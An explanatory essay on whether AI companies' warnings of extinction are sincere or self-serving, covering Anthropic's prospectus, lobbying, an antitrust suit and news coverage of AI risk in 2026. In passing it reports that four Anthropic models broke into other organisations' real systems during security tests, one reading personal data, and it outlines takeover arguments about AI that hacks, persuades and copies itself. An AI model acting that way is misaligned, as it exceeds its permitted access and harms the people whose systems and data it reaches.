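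The British government's AI Security Institute did get to evaluate the model. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it calls the model a step up from earlier ones, with the clearest improvement in simulated attacks that require many steps. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, from June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find. It found a real and large advance in exploiting software flaws, which means writing code that uses a flaw to break in. The model was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at this, and about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI found it unclear whether the model was also an advance in finding flaws. Project Glasswing's partners reported many more flaws than before, but people were also spending far more money on looking for them.

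The exploit results did not disappoint, as they should have if the announcement had been pure advertising. Outsiders could not tell how much of the improvement in finding flaws came from the model. Anthropic's motive is harder to judge than its accuracy. The company gave up sales by restricting the model, but the restriction also meant that some of the world's largest technology companies were using a product that everyone else had only heard about. Anthropic may also have limited access because the model was demanding and the company was short of chips. It has since admitted that it underestimated how much computing power it would need. In June it released a model of the same family for general use, with added safeguards. That release is consistent with Anthropic having only wanted time for repairs, but OpenAI did the same with GPT-2 after a warning that proved excessive.

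When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned in its prospectus, the document US law requires before such a sale, that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that warned only to impress customers might be expected to tone the warnings down for investors, who can sue if it misleads them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. They run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to a chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Some of the admissions would make poor advertising, including that four Anthropic models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests and that one of them read an individual's personal information.

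But a warning in a prospectus is weak evidence of candour. Companies list every risk they can think of because a shareholder who was warned has a weaker case in court, so an extra warning protects the company with almost no downside. The warning did not scare investors away. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, and that the shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price that day. Nobody knows whether investors paid more because of the warning or ignored it, as they ignore most of a prospectus.

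### Rules that rivals cannot afford

Sacks makes the best-known accusation of regulatory capture. When Amodei set out his November proposals for mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, Sacks replied that these were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his further complaint that such a system could not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. His argument about fixed costs is economically sound. If a safety review cost $10 million, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on the review, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend 50%. Timothy Carney, a conservative columnist, thinks "capture" is too mild a word because it implies that someone else wrote the rules first. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026), he describes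 big business as the father of the regulations.

Whether the accusation fits depends on which companies a law would cover. Amodei's proposals are for frontier models, which hardly any start-ups train. If a law covered only those models, the fixed costs would fall on Anthropic and a few companies of similar size. Sacks could answer that the limit won't last. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, because people can download them and strip out their safeguards. That worry is a reason to regulate small models too, so small companies have reason to fear that the rules will spread to them.

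A law that slowed the whole industry could help the leading companies even if it imposed no paperwork on start-ups, because the company in front would have less reason to fear being overtaken. Musk, who signed the 2023 pause letter and launched his own AI company within months, is a precedent of sorts for wanting competitors to wait.

The companies' lobbying over particular bills is more revealing than their essays. Companies that had issued similar warnings disagreed over California's Senate Bill 1047, which addressed the risks they had warned about. The bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it spared almost every start-up. OpenAI opposed it, even though Altman had signed the statement on extinction a year earlier, and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the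 bill and then said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported it, although his company would have had to comply.

OpenAI's record since then is still hard to reconcile with its warnings. On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman published a memo calling for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, although Brockman is a major funder of Leading the Future, the network that campaigned against Bores. Bores says OpenAI ultimately wants to stop states from regulating AI; OpenAI replied that it talks to both parties and to state governments across the country (Curi, 2026, *Washington's message to AI execs*). In October, Anthropic confused its allies with a draft safety bill that would have overridden state AI laws, because it had broadly opposed such overrides. One of its senior policy staff later retracted parts of the draft. The company says it accepts an override only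 if the federal rules are rigorous.

This looks more like ordinary corporate lobbying, in which companies prefer one set of national rules to fifty sets of state rules and resist the bills that would bind them soonest, than like a plan to crush start-ups. The companies may still believe their warnings, but any fear they have has not been strong enough to make them support every serious attempt to regulate them.

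### An advertisement or a cartel?

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published his first call for the industry to slow down, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind those services, alleging that they had made an illegal agreement. This accusation is almost the reverse of the claim that the companies' warnings are just marketing. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes the case, which the four want to bring on behalf of all such subscribers in the United States.

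Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to limit competition. In a typical cartel, companies agree to charge more or produce less. The plaintiffs allege an agreement to improve more slowly, which would leave subscribers paying for a worse product than competition would have given them. They object to companies agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to one company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or even for an exemption from competition law.

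The warnings therefore play a different part in the lawsuit than in the marketing theory. An advertisement harms customers by making a product seem better than it is, and it works best if the company has no intention of slowing down. A restraint on trade requires the companies to do what they said, which leaves customers with a worse product than they would have had. If the calls for a slowdown were only publicity, the models would improve as fast as ever and subscribers would have lost nothing. The companies could still be acting out of self-interest, as a cartel does, because agreeing not to race can save them billions of dollars on chips. But critics who also call the warnings a sales pitch need to explain how the companies gain both from promising better products and from withholding them.

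The lawsuit does not rest on any claim that AI is safe. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. His clients' difficulty is proving that there was an agreement. Most of the coordination they describe consists of public statements, including the July letter in which employees asked the government for help, and executives can praise an essay without promising one another anything.

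Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some conversations about safety. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks told the companies they wanted the waiver "so you can form a cartel". But he also said the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was to "agree not to build it", which is close to what the plaintiffs say is illegal. He prefers product liability, under which companies pay for the harm they cause. Fear of lawsuits can make a company more careful, but liability cannot compensate anyone for human extinction. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from even smaller disasters.

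### Looking like the responsible company

The reputational benefit is the easiest to establish, because Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on responsible practices to attract recruits. Customers and officials may also favour a responsible company. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, thinks that describing AI as almost supernaturally dangerous makes people feel powerless. People who feel that way may be reassured to hear that someone conscientious is in charge.

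Anthropic's record of admitting failures is mixed. In late September Amodei attended a meeting with Trump about AI safety and did not mention that Anthropic's models had been involved in incidents affecting government websites. The company told officials on 8 October and published a blog post the following evening, a Friday. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the agencies once it had finished its reviews. Even if so, a company that wants credit for openness has a particular duty to tell officials about such incidents promptly.

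Anthropic has also kept promises when doing so hurt its business. Early in 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that the company now warns investors of lasting damage from the dispute. This is good evidence that Anthropic will lose business over a principle, although the principle concerned what people do with AI, not whether AI might escape their control. The company's warnings about catastrophe have also failed to win it favour in Washington. Senator Bernie Moreno complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary", and Curi found that even officials who favour AI wished its leaders would stop talking.

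People who leave these companies, such as Hinton, provide a cleaner test, since they no longer benefit from the company's good name. Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before the share sale, Sacks suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" it (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). But Coxon accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", which would be odd publicity for the company. Departing employees may gain attention or a new career, but few people would give up most of their family's wealth for a claim they think is false.

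Many who stay seem to share the fear. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer thought the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Employees who spoke to Mills also feared that executives would choose profit over safety and said those executives had lost touch with the danger, criticism that no company would plant to look responsible. The story could still help sell the next models by showing customers how powerful they are, and it appeared five days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Because the sources are anonymous, outsiders can't tell how many employees hold these views. Anthropic did not deny the problem. A spokesperson said that keeping a model internal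 "doesn't make it safe" and pointed to the company's recent training delay.

AI developers' continued work on the technology is poor evidence that their fear of extinction is fake, because people can fear something and still work on it and profit from it. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* lists reasons why they carry on. Many expect enormous benefits if things go well, or believe that someone else will build superintelligence anyway. Some want a financial stake in the future before AI disrupts everyone's work. Yudkowsky and Soares, who have no wish to defend the labs, add in *Making Sense of the Death Race* that inventors have often died from their own inventions. Their example is Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer who died when an engine exploded in 1930.

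### What a motive can and cannot tell a listener

In 1954, American cigarette companies took out newspaper advertisements saying they believed their products were not injurious to health. A drug company that prints "may cause liver damage" on a leaflet is also protecting itself, since the law requires the warning and patients could sue if it were missing. Both statements serve the company's interests, but only the drug warning is good evidence. The cigarette companies would have denied the danger whether or not smoking was deadly, because their sales depended on it. A drug company loses sales with each serious warning, so it has little reason to invent one.

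The same idea can be put as a sum:

odds after hearing the statement = odds before × (chance of the statement if the danger is real ÷ chance of it if the danger is not real)

Suppose a listener puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 19, and then hears a company warn about it. If the company is twice as likely to warn when the danger is real than when it is not, the odds become 2 to 19, or about 9.5 per cent. If the company would warn just as often either way, because warnings sell, the estimate stays at 5 per cent. A selfish motive can make a warning worthless as evidence, but the warning would be evidence of safety only if companies warned more often when there was no danger. A listener who believes that companies "only say it to sell shares" therefore has a reason to return to their earlier estimate, but not to conclude that the risk is zero.

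Drug makers list so many side effects in their leaflets, for legal reasons, that a patient learns little from any single one, and much the same is true of Anthropic's 69,800 words. A regulator has usually seen trials behind a warning about liver damage, but nobody can run a trial to test whether AI would cause human extinction.

How far to trust an AI company depends on what it is claiming. It deserves the least trust when it says its own safeguards are adequate, because that claim most resembles the cigarette companies' statements, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring show why outsiders should check. When a company boasts about a new model's dangerous abilities, readers should wait for tests like those on Mythos Preview, which may confirm part of the claim and leave the rest unresolved. When a company recommends a law, listeners can set aside its motive and ask who would bear the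 costs. Admissions of specific failures, such as those about the four models that broke into other organisations' systems, are the most believable things these companies publish, and if they mislead, they probably understate the failure.

People who play down the danger have interests as well. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and he wants to protect start-ups, the kind of company venture capitalists invest in.

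An executive's estimate of the chance of extinction falls in between. It is probably sincere, but the executive's status rises with the power of the technology, and no outside test can correct the estimate. A listener could ignore every such estimate and lose very little, because Bostrom's argument and Hinton's warning would remain, as would the 5 per cent median from AI Impacts' survey, which came mostly from researchers unknown to investors.

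## How news media have told the story

Most people who know an AI executive's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction learned it from a journalist, who also chose the headline and whom else to quote. Some critics accuse these journalists of spreading hysteria, while others accuse them of making the public complacent. Researchers have counted and classified tens of thousands of articles about AI, which makes it possible to check some of these complaints.

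### Four waves of coverage

The earliest warnings were mainly for specialists and reached few newspaper readers. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 his wartime colleague I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would design better machines. He thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, reached a wider audience in April 2000 with his WIRED essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us".

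The second wave of coverage came in 2014 and 2015. It drew on the argument in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and quoted two famous men who were not AI researchers. Elon Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", and Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) counts the articles about AI in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from 2010 to 2024. The newspapers published very few until 2015. The number then rose to a peak in 2019, fell, and rose sharply in 2023. Hawking and Musk therefore made headlines when these newspapers published little about AI, which may be one source of the belief that AI news is mostly about doom.

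The surge of 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT, and this time the people giving the warnings included leading AI scientists. The one-sentence statement on extinction came after the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google, and it gave reporters a frightening warning but no proposal to examine. A week later, the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) interviewed John Mecklin, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, about how to cover the subject. CJR's *John Mecklin on AI as an existential story* (2023) quotes Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who said the statement's organisers had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions".

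News coverage of extinction declined in 2024 and 2025 while coverage of AI did not, though the evidence for this is indirect. Lichtenberg recalls that when Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left the company in May 2024 after disputes over safety, much of the public took it for an internal corporate drama. The media-monitoring firm Carma examined 12,000 articles from 2025, from 500 outlets in 37 markets. According to Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, ChatGPT appeared in 36 per cent of the coverage and the Chinese developer DeepSeek came second with 19 per cent. Among AI leaders, Sam Altman had 33 per cent of the coverage and Musk 27 per cent, while Dario Amodei, who warned about catastrophe more persistently than either, had 4 per cent. Names are a rough guide to subject matter, but these figures suggest that reporters were following products, companies and the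 race with China.

The fourth wave began in September 2026 with a resignation.

### How much AI news is about extinction?

The largest relevant count covers the surge of 2023 and the first part of the lull. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, began with 1.2 million links to English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. They kept only links to national news outlets with a rating for political bias, and could download 42,853 articles. They then used a language model, GPT-4o, which identified 16,312 articles from 27 countries that described harm from AI and sorted the harms into categories. One article could fall into several categories.

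| Type of risk | Examples | Share of articles describing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, violent content | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

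Existential risk ranks fifth of six categories, with about 1,180 articles, less than 3 per cent of all the AI articles that Allaham and colleagues downloaded. The category is broad, covering human extinction as well as a loss of control that leads to war or cyber conflict.

The figures are approximate because GPT-4o agreed only moderately well with human coders. In a test on 1,060 descriptions of harm, it put about 15 per cent into plainly wrong categories. Allaham and colleagues left out six other categories because GPT-4o classified them too poorly. For the six they kept, it found at least 70 per cent of the cases that humans had found. Even if it missed three in ten mentions of existential risk and never reported one by mistake, the true share would be only about 10 per cent. A more serious problem is that they could not download most of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls,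 so their sample may not represent newspapers that charge for access well.

The share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0 per cent, and lowest in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, at 9.1 per cent compared with 6.8 per cent.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, looked more closely at national and political differences. It used 12,385 American, British, Indian, Australian, Israeli and South African articles about harm, drawn from the same database and period, so the two studies are not independent. Economic, social and environmental harms appeared in 44.6 per cent of the South African articles and 25.1 per cent of the Israeli ones. Malicious use was most prominent in Australia (38.6 per cent) and least prominent in the United States (31.1 per cent).

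This second study has no separate figure for extinction, which it includes in a category called "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That category accounted for about a fifth of the American articles, but it also covers chatbots that are merely unreliable, so a fifth is not the share of news about extinction. Within the category, left-leaning American outlets wrote about weak guardrails and systems that did not work well, while right-leaning ones wrote about AI that might "annihilate" humankind or escape human control.

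Right-leaning outlets gave extinction more attention up to 2024, but among the public it was liberals whose concern had risen by September 2026. The right-leaning outlets' main worry was malicious use, which they mentioned in 43.1 per cent of their articles. The examples include governments using AI to "push a leftist agenda".

### Cautious, alarmist or dramatic?

Vicsek and her co-authors studied how favourably journalists portray AI overall, which counts of extinction mentions don't measure. Three graduate students read and coded 208 articles published in the three big American newspapers between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits outweighed costs in 46 per cent of the articles, and the reverse was true in 37 per cent. Grand promises were rare, and reporters wrote more often about AI that had fallen short of earlier promises. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence,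 and only five mentioned mass unemployment. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and it was usually used to argue that somebody was exaggerating.

Vicsek and colleagues conclude that this coverage was cautious rather than hyped. The year they studied ended five months before the release of ChatGPT, so their findings are best read as describing coverage before the surge.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares articles from before and after ChatGPT's release, using software that detects how sentences present their subjects. It reports a shift towards "a more cautious and even alarmist stance", but cannot show that ChatGPT caused it. Other researchers disagree about the tone of this period, and Vicsek and colleagues cite a preprint that found positive coverage still dominant. Results can depend on whether a study analyses headlines, whole articles or individual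 sentences, and a newspaper's coverage can become more alarmist while still containing more good news about AI than bad.

João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied coverage of AI in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they reject the idea of "hype" and prefer to call the coverage a "mediated technological drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over a technology and journalists take part too. All three papers presented AI as bound to transform society, though nobody knew how, and often compared it with nuclear weapons and climate change.

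Magalhães argues that by presenting AI as inevitable, journalists served the interests of technology companies even when their coverage was critical, because they gave too little space to people who wanted to resist AI. A story in which superintelligence is certain to arrive and might kill everyone has the same flaw. It leaves out the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence, which is what campaigners for a ban are asking for.

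### Volume and prominence

About 93 per cent of the articles that described harm from AI did not mention existential risk. On these figures, doom did not dominate AI news from 2022 to 2024, at least by volume, contrary to common belief.

People who hold the belief may be thinking of where a story appears, how large its headline is and how many people read it, none of which these studies measured. A front-page story about extinction and a paragraph about it deep in the business section each count as one article. Readers are also more likely to remember a warning that they might die than an item about data protection.

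The share of AI articles that mention extinction can fall even as their number rises. A newspaper might publish 100 articles about AI one year, 10 of which mention extinction, and 1,000 the next, 70 of which do. The share would fall from 10 per cent to 7, but a regular reader would see seven times as many articles mentioning extinction. Something like this probably happened in 2023. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* describes an increase in AI coverage so large that almost any related topic would have taken up more space than before.

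Articles about jobs, manipulation, privacy and discrimination far outnumbered those about extinction, which is evidence against the claim that coverage of extinction displaced coverage of other harms. The figures don't prove that readers were mistaken, though.

While some critics accuse the press of hysteria about AI, others think it doesn't take AI seriously enough. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk complains that a "depressingly large share" of what outlets like the New York Times and NPR publish about AI refuses to take its power seriously. One of his examples is a writer who attacks ChatGPT but admits never having used it. Mounk does not count articles, and he acknowledges that the same outlets also publish smart assessments. Both complaints can be true, because large newspapers publish many writers.

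### The conventions of the extinction story

Journalists have covered the risk of extinction from AI by the same rules they use for any dispute among experts, and some of those rules suit the subject badly.

One habit in news coverage of AI risk is leading with a number. A probability fits in a headline, but the event, the deadline and the assumptions behind it usually don't. Scribner handles this better than most, explaining before listing some well-known p(doom) estimates that no scientific method can establish the odds and that "doom" means different things to different people. People who read only the headline still miss these caveats.

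Quoting opposing views for balance can mislead readers. Scribner sets Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99 per cent estimate of the chance of AI doom against Yann LeCun's view that it is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. In reporting on climate change, giving equal space to both sides misled readers because nearly all the scientists were on one side. AI researchers are divided, so quoting both camps is fair, but quoting only the extremes leaves out the people in between, including the typical researcher in the AI Impacts survey, who put the chance at 5 per cent. Reporting that "experts are divided" also leaves readers unsure whether they disagree about the danger itself, its timing or what to do about it.

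In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Rasmus Nielsen, writing as director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, mentions articles illustrated with a robot from the *Terminator* films. Such a picture makes a warning about AI look silly to some readers and misinforms the rest, because the takeover argument concerns software that hacks systems, persuades people and copies itself, none of which requires a robot body. Horvathova, in a master's thesis at the London School of Economics, examined how British news stories about existential risk overlap with science fiction.

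Some reporters attribute the extreme tone of AI coverage to the claims they are covering. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of AI "panic", asked several of them why coverage of AI was so much more extreme than coverage of social media had been. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, one replies that people could potentially do far more with AI than with Facebook. Another points out that few transformative technologies have been seen as existential risks.

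Reporters also turn arguments into stories about people. They can quickly check the age of the person giving the warning, the shares they own and the job they left, but nobody can quickly check a forecast about superintelligence. Such details help readers judge whether someone is sincere. They can also replace any account of why the person is worried, so readers may learn very little about the danger from a profile of a "doomer".

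### Who gets quoted, and who pays

The best-supported criticism of AI journalism is that it depends heavily on the industry. Nielsen cites a 2018 study of British news in which nearly 60 per cent of the articles were tied to companies' products, initiatives or announcements. Industry supplied 33 per cent of the sources, almost twice as many as universities. He concludes that industry tends to lead the coverage and that journalists often take its claims at face value. He thinks this describes the press better than the complaint about "killer robots" he hears from people in technology.

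Vicsek and colleagues found that articles were more often positive when the people quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion. In 52 of their 208 articles, everyone quoted had such a stake, and 71 per cent of those articles were mainly positive. The share was 46 per cent when reporters also quoted other sources, and 12 per cent when nobody quoted had a stake. Activists appeared in only eight articles.

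Part of this pattern may come from the choice of subject, since a reporter covering a product launch will quote the company and describe what the product does even when other sources are available. Journalists can also argue that only insiders know what unreleased models can do, so excluding them would leave readers worse informed. Reporters can also disagree with their sources. In 21 per cent of the articles that quoted only people with a stake, the overall picture was still negative, mostly because the journalists voiced their own doubts.

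People blame reliance on industry sources for both cheerful and terrifying coverage. The two complaints are compatible because different insiders give reporters different accounts. Reporters hear about products from company press offices and get warnings from people who have just resigned. Of the articles that quoted former employees of technology companies, 56 per cent were mainly negative, though there were only 32 such articles. In both cases reporters are relying on people who have worked for the company, and may still be leaving out the artists, content moderators and outside researchers whom Timnit Gebru wants the public to hear.

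The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for early-career reporters to work in established newsrooms. Its donors have included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, which both also spend money on reducing existential risk. Critics suspect that such donors are paying for alarming coverage. Defenders answer that the newsrooms choose and edit the stories, that donors have no say in them, and that many newsrooms could not otherwise afford a specialist.

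AI companies pay news organisations too. OpenAI has licensing agreements with publishers such as the Associated Press and News Corp, while the New York Times is suing it for using its articles without permission. Reporters also use the products they write about. Fortune disclosed that its journalists had used generative AI as a research tool for Lichtenberg's article about the September panic. If donors' money can bias a story, these ties could too. None of the content analyses compares reporters with and without such funding, so its effect on coverage is unknown, though publishers can disclose it to readers.

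### Jacob Coxon's post and Evan Hubinger's reply

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that the people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that the two companies were "gambling with our lives".

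Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that the researcher thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. He thought this was because researchers who can see the hazards carry on, believing that a rival would move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

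By the next morning Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. His colleague Samuel Marks added that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

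Coxon gave interviews the same day, and views of the post grew quickly. Axios reported over 110 million. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, reported more than 150 million by the afternoon of 10 September. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so the figure does not measure how many people saw the post or agreed with it. The story reached people who seldom read about AI. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously, and an arts reporter asked Forlini in a group chat what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse".

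Very little of this was new. Lichtenberg counts at least four earlier resignations or mass statements over safety since 2023. Hinton's estimate was as high as Hubinger's, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the statement on extinction three years before. Yet Scribner's article opens with the claim that researchers "shook the world" when they "publicly acknowledged" the danger, which implies that they had not done so before. The new development was that a man in charge of alignment at a leading company, while still employed there, had confirmed what a departing colleague said about it.

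### Gaffe, alarm or marketing?

Axios reported that people widely saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible communications blunder or calculated fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. Outside the labs, many people took it simply as a safety warning.

The word "gaffe" describes the reaction to Hubinger's post better than the post itself. A gaffe is usually something the speaker would like to take back, and Hubinger had only said what he and others in the field had long believed. He was using what Axios calls a "probabilistic dialect". In a lab, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, but members of the public compared it with the odds they would accept from an aircraft or a drug. His wording did at least make clear that the figure was a personal estimate.

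Coxon had tried to head off the marketing theory in the post itself. He insisted that it was "not a marketing stunt" and said that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The next day he gave a better answer. He had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. He still had a financial interest in AI through a stake in OpenAI.

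The theory fits Hubinger better, since he stayed at the company. Still, someone writing an advertisement would probably have left out the admission that the company had no plan. Few of the people speculating about his motives could find out what they were, but motives were easier to argue about than his estimate, so they took up much of the discussion.

### What reporters could check

Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, thought Coxon's warning was serious but frustratingly vague. Coxon named no project that ought to be shut down, no leader who should resign and no law that would help, and he published no emails or screenshots. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Ian Krietzberg of Puck said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company, because he had revealed nothing about them that was not already public. Axios, however, called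 him a whistleblower in the headline of its scoop.

Krietzberg is right about the word. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he worried about what the pressure would do in future. His post is therefore useful evidence of what people inside the labs believe, but not evidence of misconduct. This also limited what reporters could do next, because they can try to verify a leaked memo but usually follow up a forecast by looking for more people with forecasts.

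Forlini disagreed with those who thought he had done more harm than good. By speaking without documents, he may have made it easier for other employees to speak. In any case, he appealed mainly to fellow researchers, asking them to consider whether they wanted to keep doing this work. That was a reasonable request, but the arts reporter in the group chat could not act on it.

### Explainers, rebuttals and reactions

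Explainers appeared within days, and most followed the same format as Scribner's, with a list of ways AI might kill people, some probabilities and a paragraph of reassurance. The Society of Environmental Journalists recommended one to its members, *AI Could Possibly End Humanity. How Are Humans Supposed to Process That?* (2026). Besides bioweapons and drone wars, it gave a general audience a cruder version of what theorists call gradual disempowerment, in which AI slowly destroys society by hoarding resources until people lack food, housing or medicine.

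Rebuttals appeared just as quickly. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that the danger comes from one narrow kind of system. An AI agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly asks a language model what to do next and then does it. Newport thinks such programs become dangerous when their makers give them hacking tools, remove the model's guardrails, leave out checks on their actions and let them run for days without supervision. He doubts they could become superintelligent, and he proposes that companies stop making this kind of system more powerful, which he says would cost them almost nothing.

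Newport's description is much more concrete than most of the September coverage, and it gives regulators something specific to regulate. His assurance about the cost is harder to accept, because companies compete to sell agents that can work longer without help. He also has to guess that Hubinger had these agents in mind, although Hubinger's post was about superintelligence. Despite his scorn, Newport ends up close to the campaigners' position, calling the companies reckless and asking whether Congress should act. The article's headline is at least as alarming as anything he criticises, because it suggests a threat that nobody at Anthropic had made.

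In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), the technology writer Karl Bode blames media dependent on advertising for falling into a "hysterical froth" over claims with no evidence behind them, and says the coverage left out words like "corruption" and "deregulation". In a follow-up, *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), he says the AI industry talked reporters into this coverage. Bode is persuasive about incentives, since a story about the end of the world attracts more readers than one about a weakened regulator.

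But Bode attributes to Coxon the belief that software will soon gain "full human-level awareness", and says that Hubinger calculated the odds of it becoming sentient. The passages that Stanciuc and Axios quote are about extremely capable systems that people cannot control, and mention neither awareness nor sentience. Such systems would be dangerous whether or not they felt anything. Bode also mentions Coxon's four months at Anthropic but leaves out the years at OpenAI. He grants that criminals may use AI agents to make bioweapons or attack power grids, so he disputes the takeover scenario but not the idea that AI could kill people on a large scale.

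Older arguments came back almost unchanged, though most were new to the audience. On 14 September alone, two writers revived the distraction argument. Lennard objected in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption makes people overlook data centres and AI weapons. Philip Ball argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. Bode repeated the argument from human frailty, claiming that the real problem is human ignorance and bad behaviour. Newport's advice to stop building the dangerous kind of agent added a technical specification to Steven Pinker's "don't build one". On the other side of the debate, Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten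 chance of catastrophe.

Politicians reacted faster than they had to any earlier warning. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for senators. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked that week for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety "before it is too late". These responses were news whether or not Coxon was right, and reporting them spread the original warning further.

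Soon journalists began to examine the coverage itself. On 19 September the American radio programme On the Media broadcast *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*. Three days later the Irish Times published Linehan's *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (2026), which found that coverage of the debate left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". That complaint is fair after two weeks of explainers, although nobody had an answer to the central question for reporters to pass on.

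### The coverage by December

By early December, business and political reporters were regularly covering extinction risk. They described it as a risk listed in Anthropic's prospectus, a reason for the laws that Amodei and Sanders proposed, and a fear that Anthropic and OpenAI employees expressed anonymously about their companies' unreleased models. These stories usually relied on a document, a bill or several sources, so they partly met Forlini's demand for specifics and did not need a viral post to justify them.

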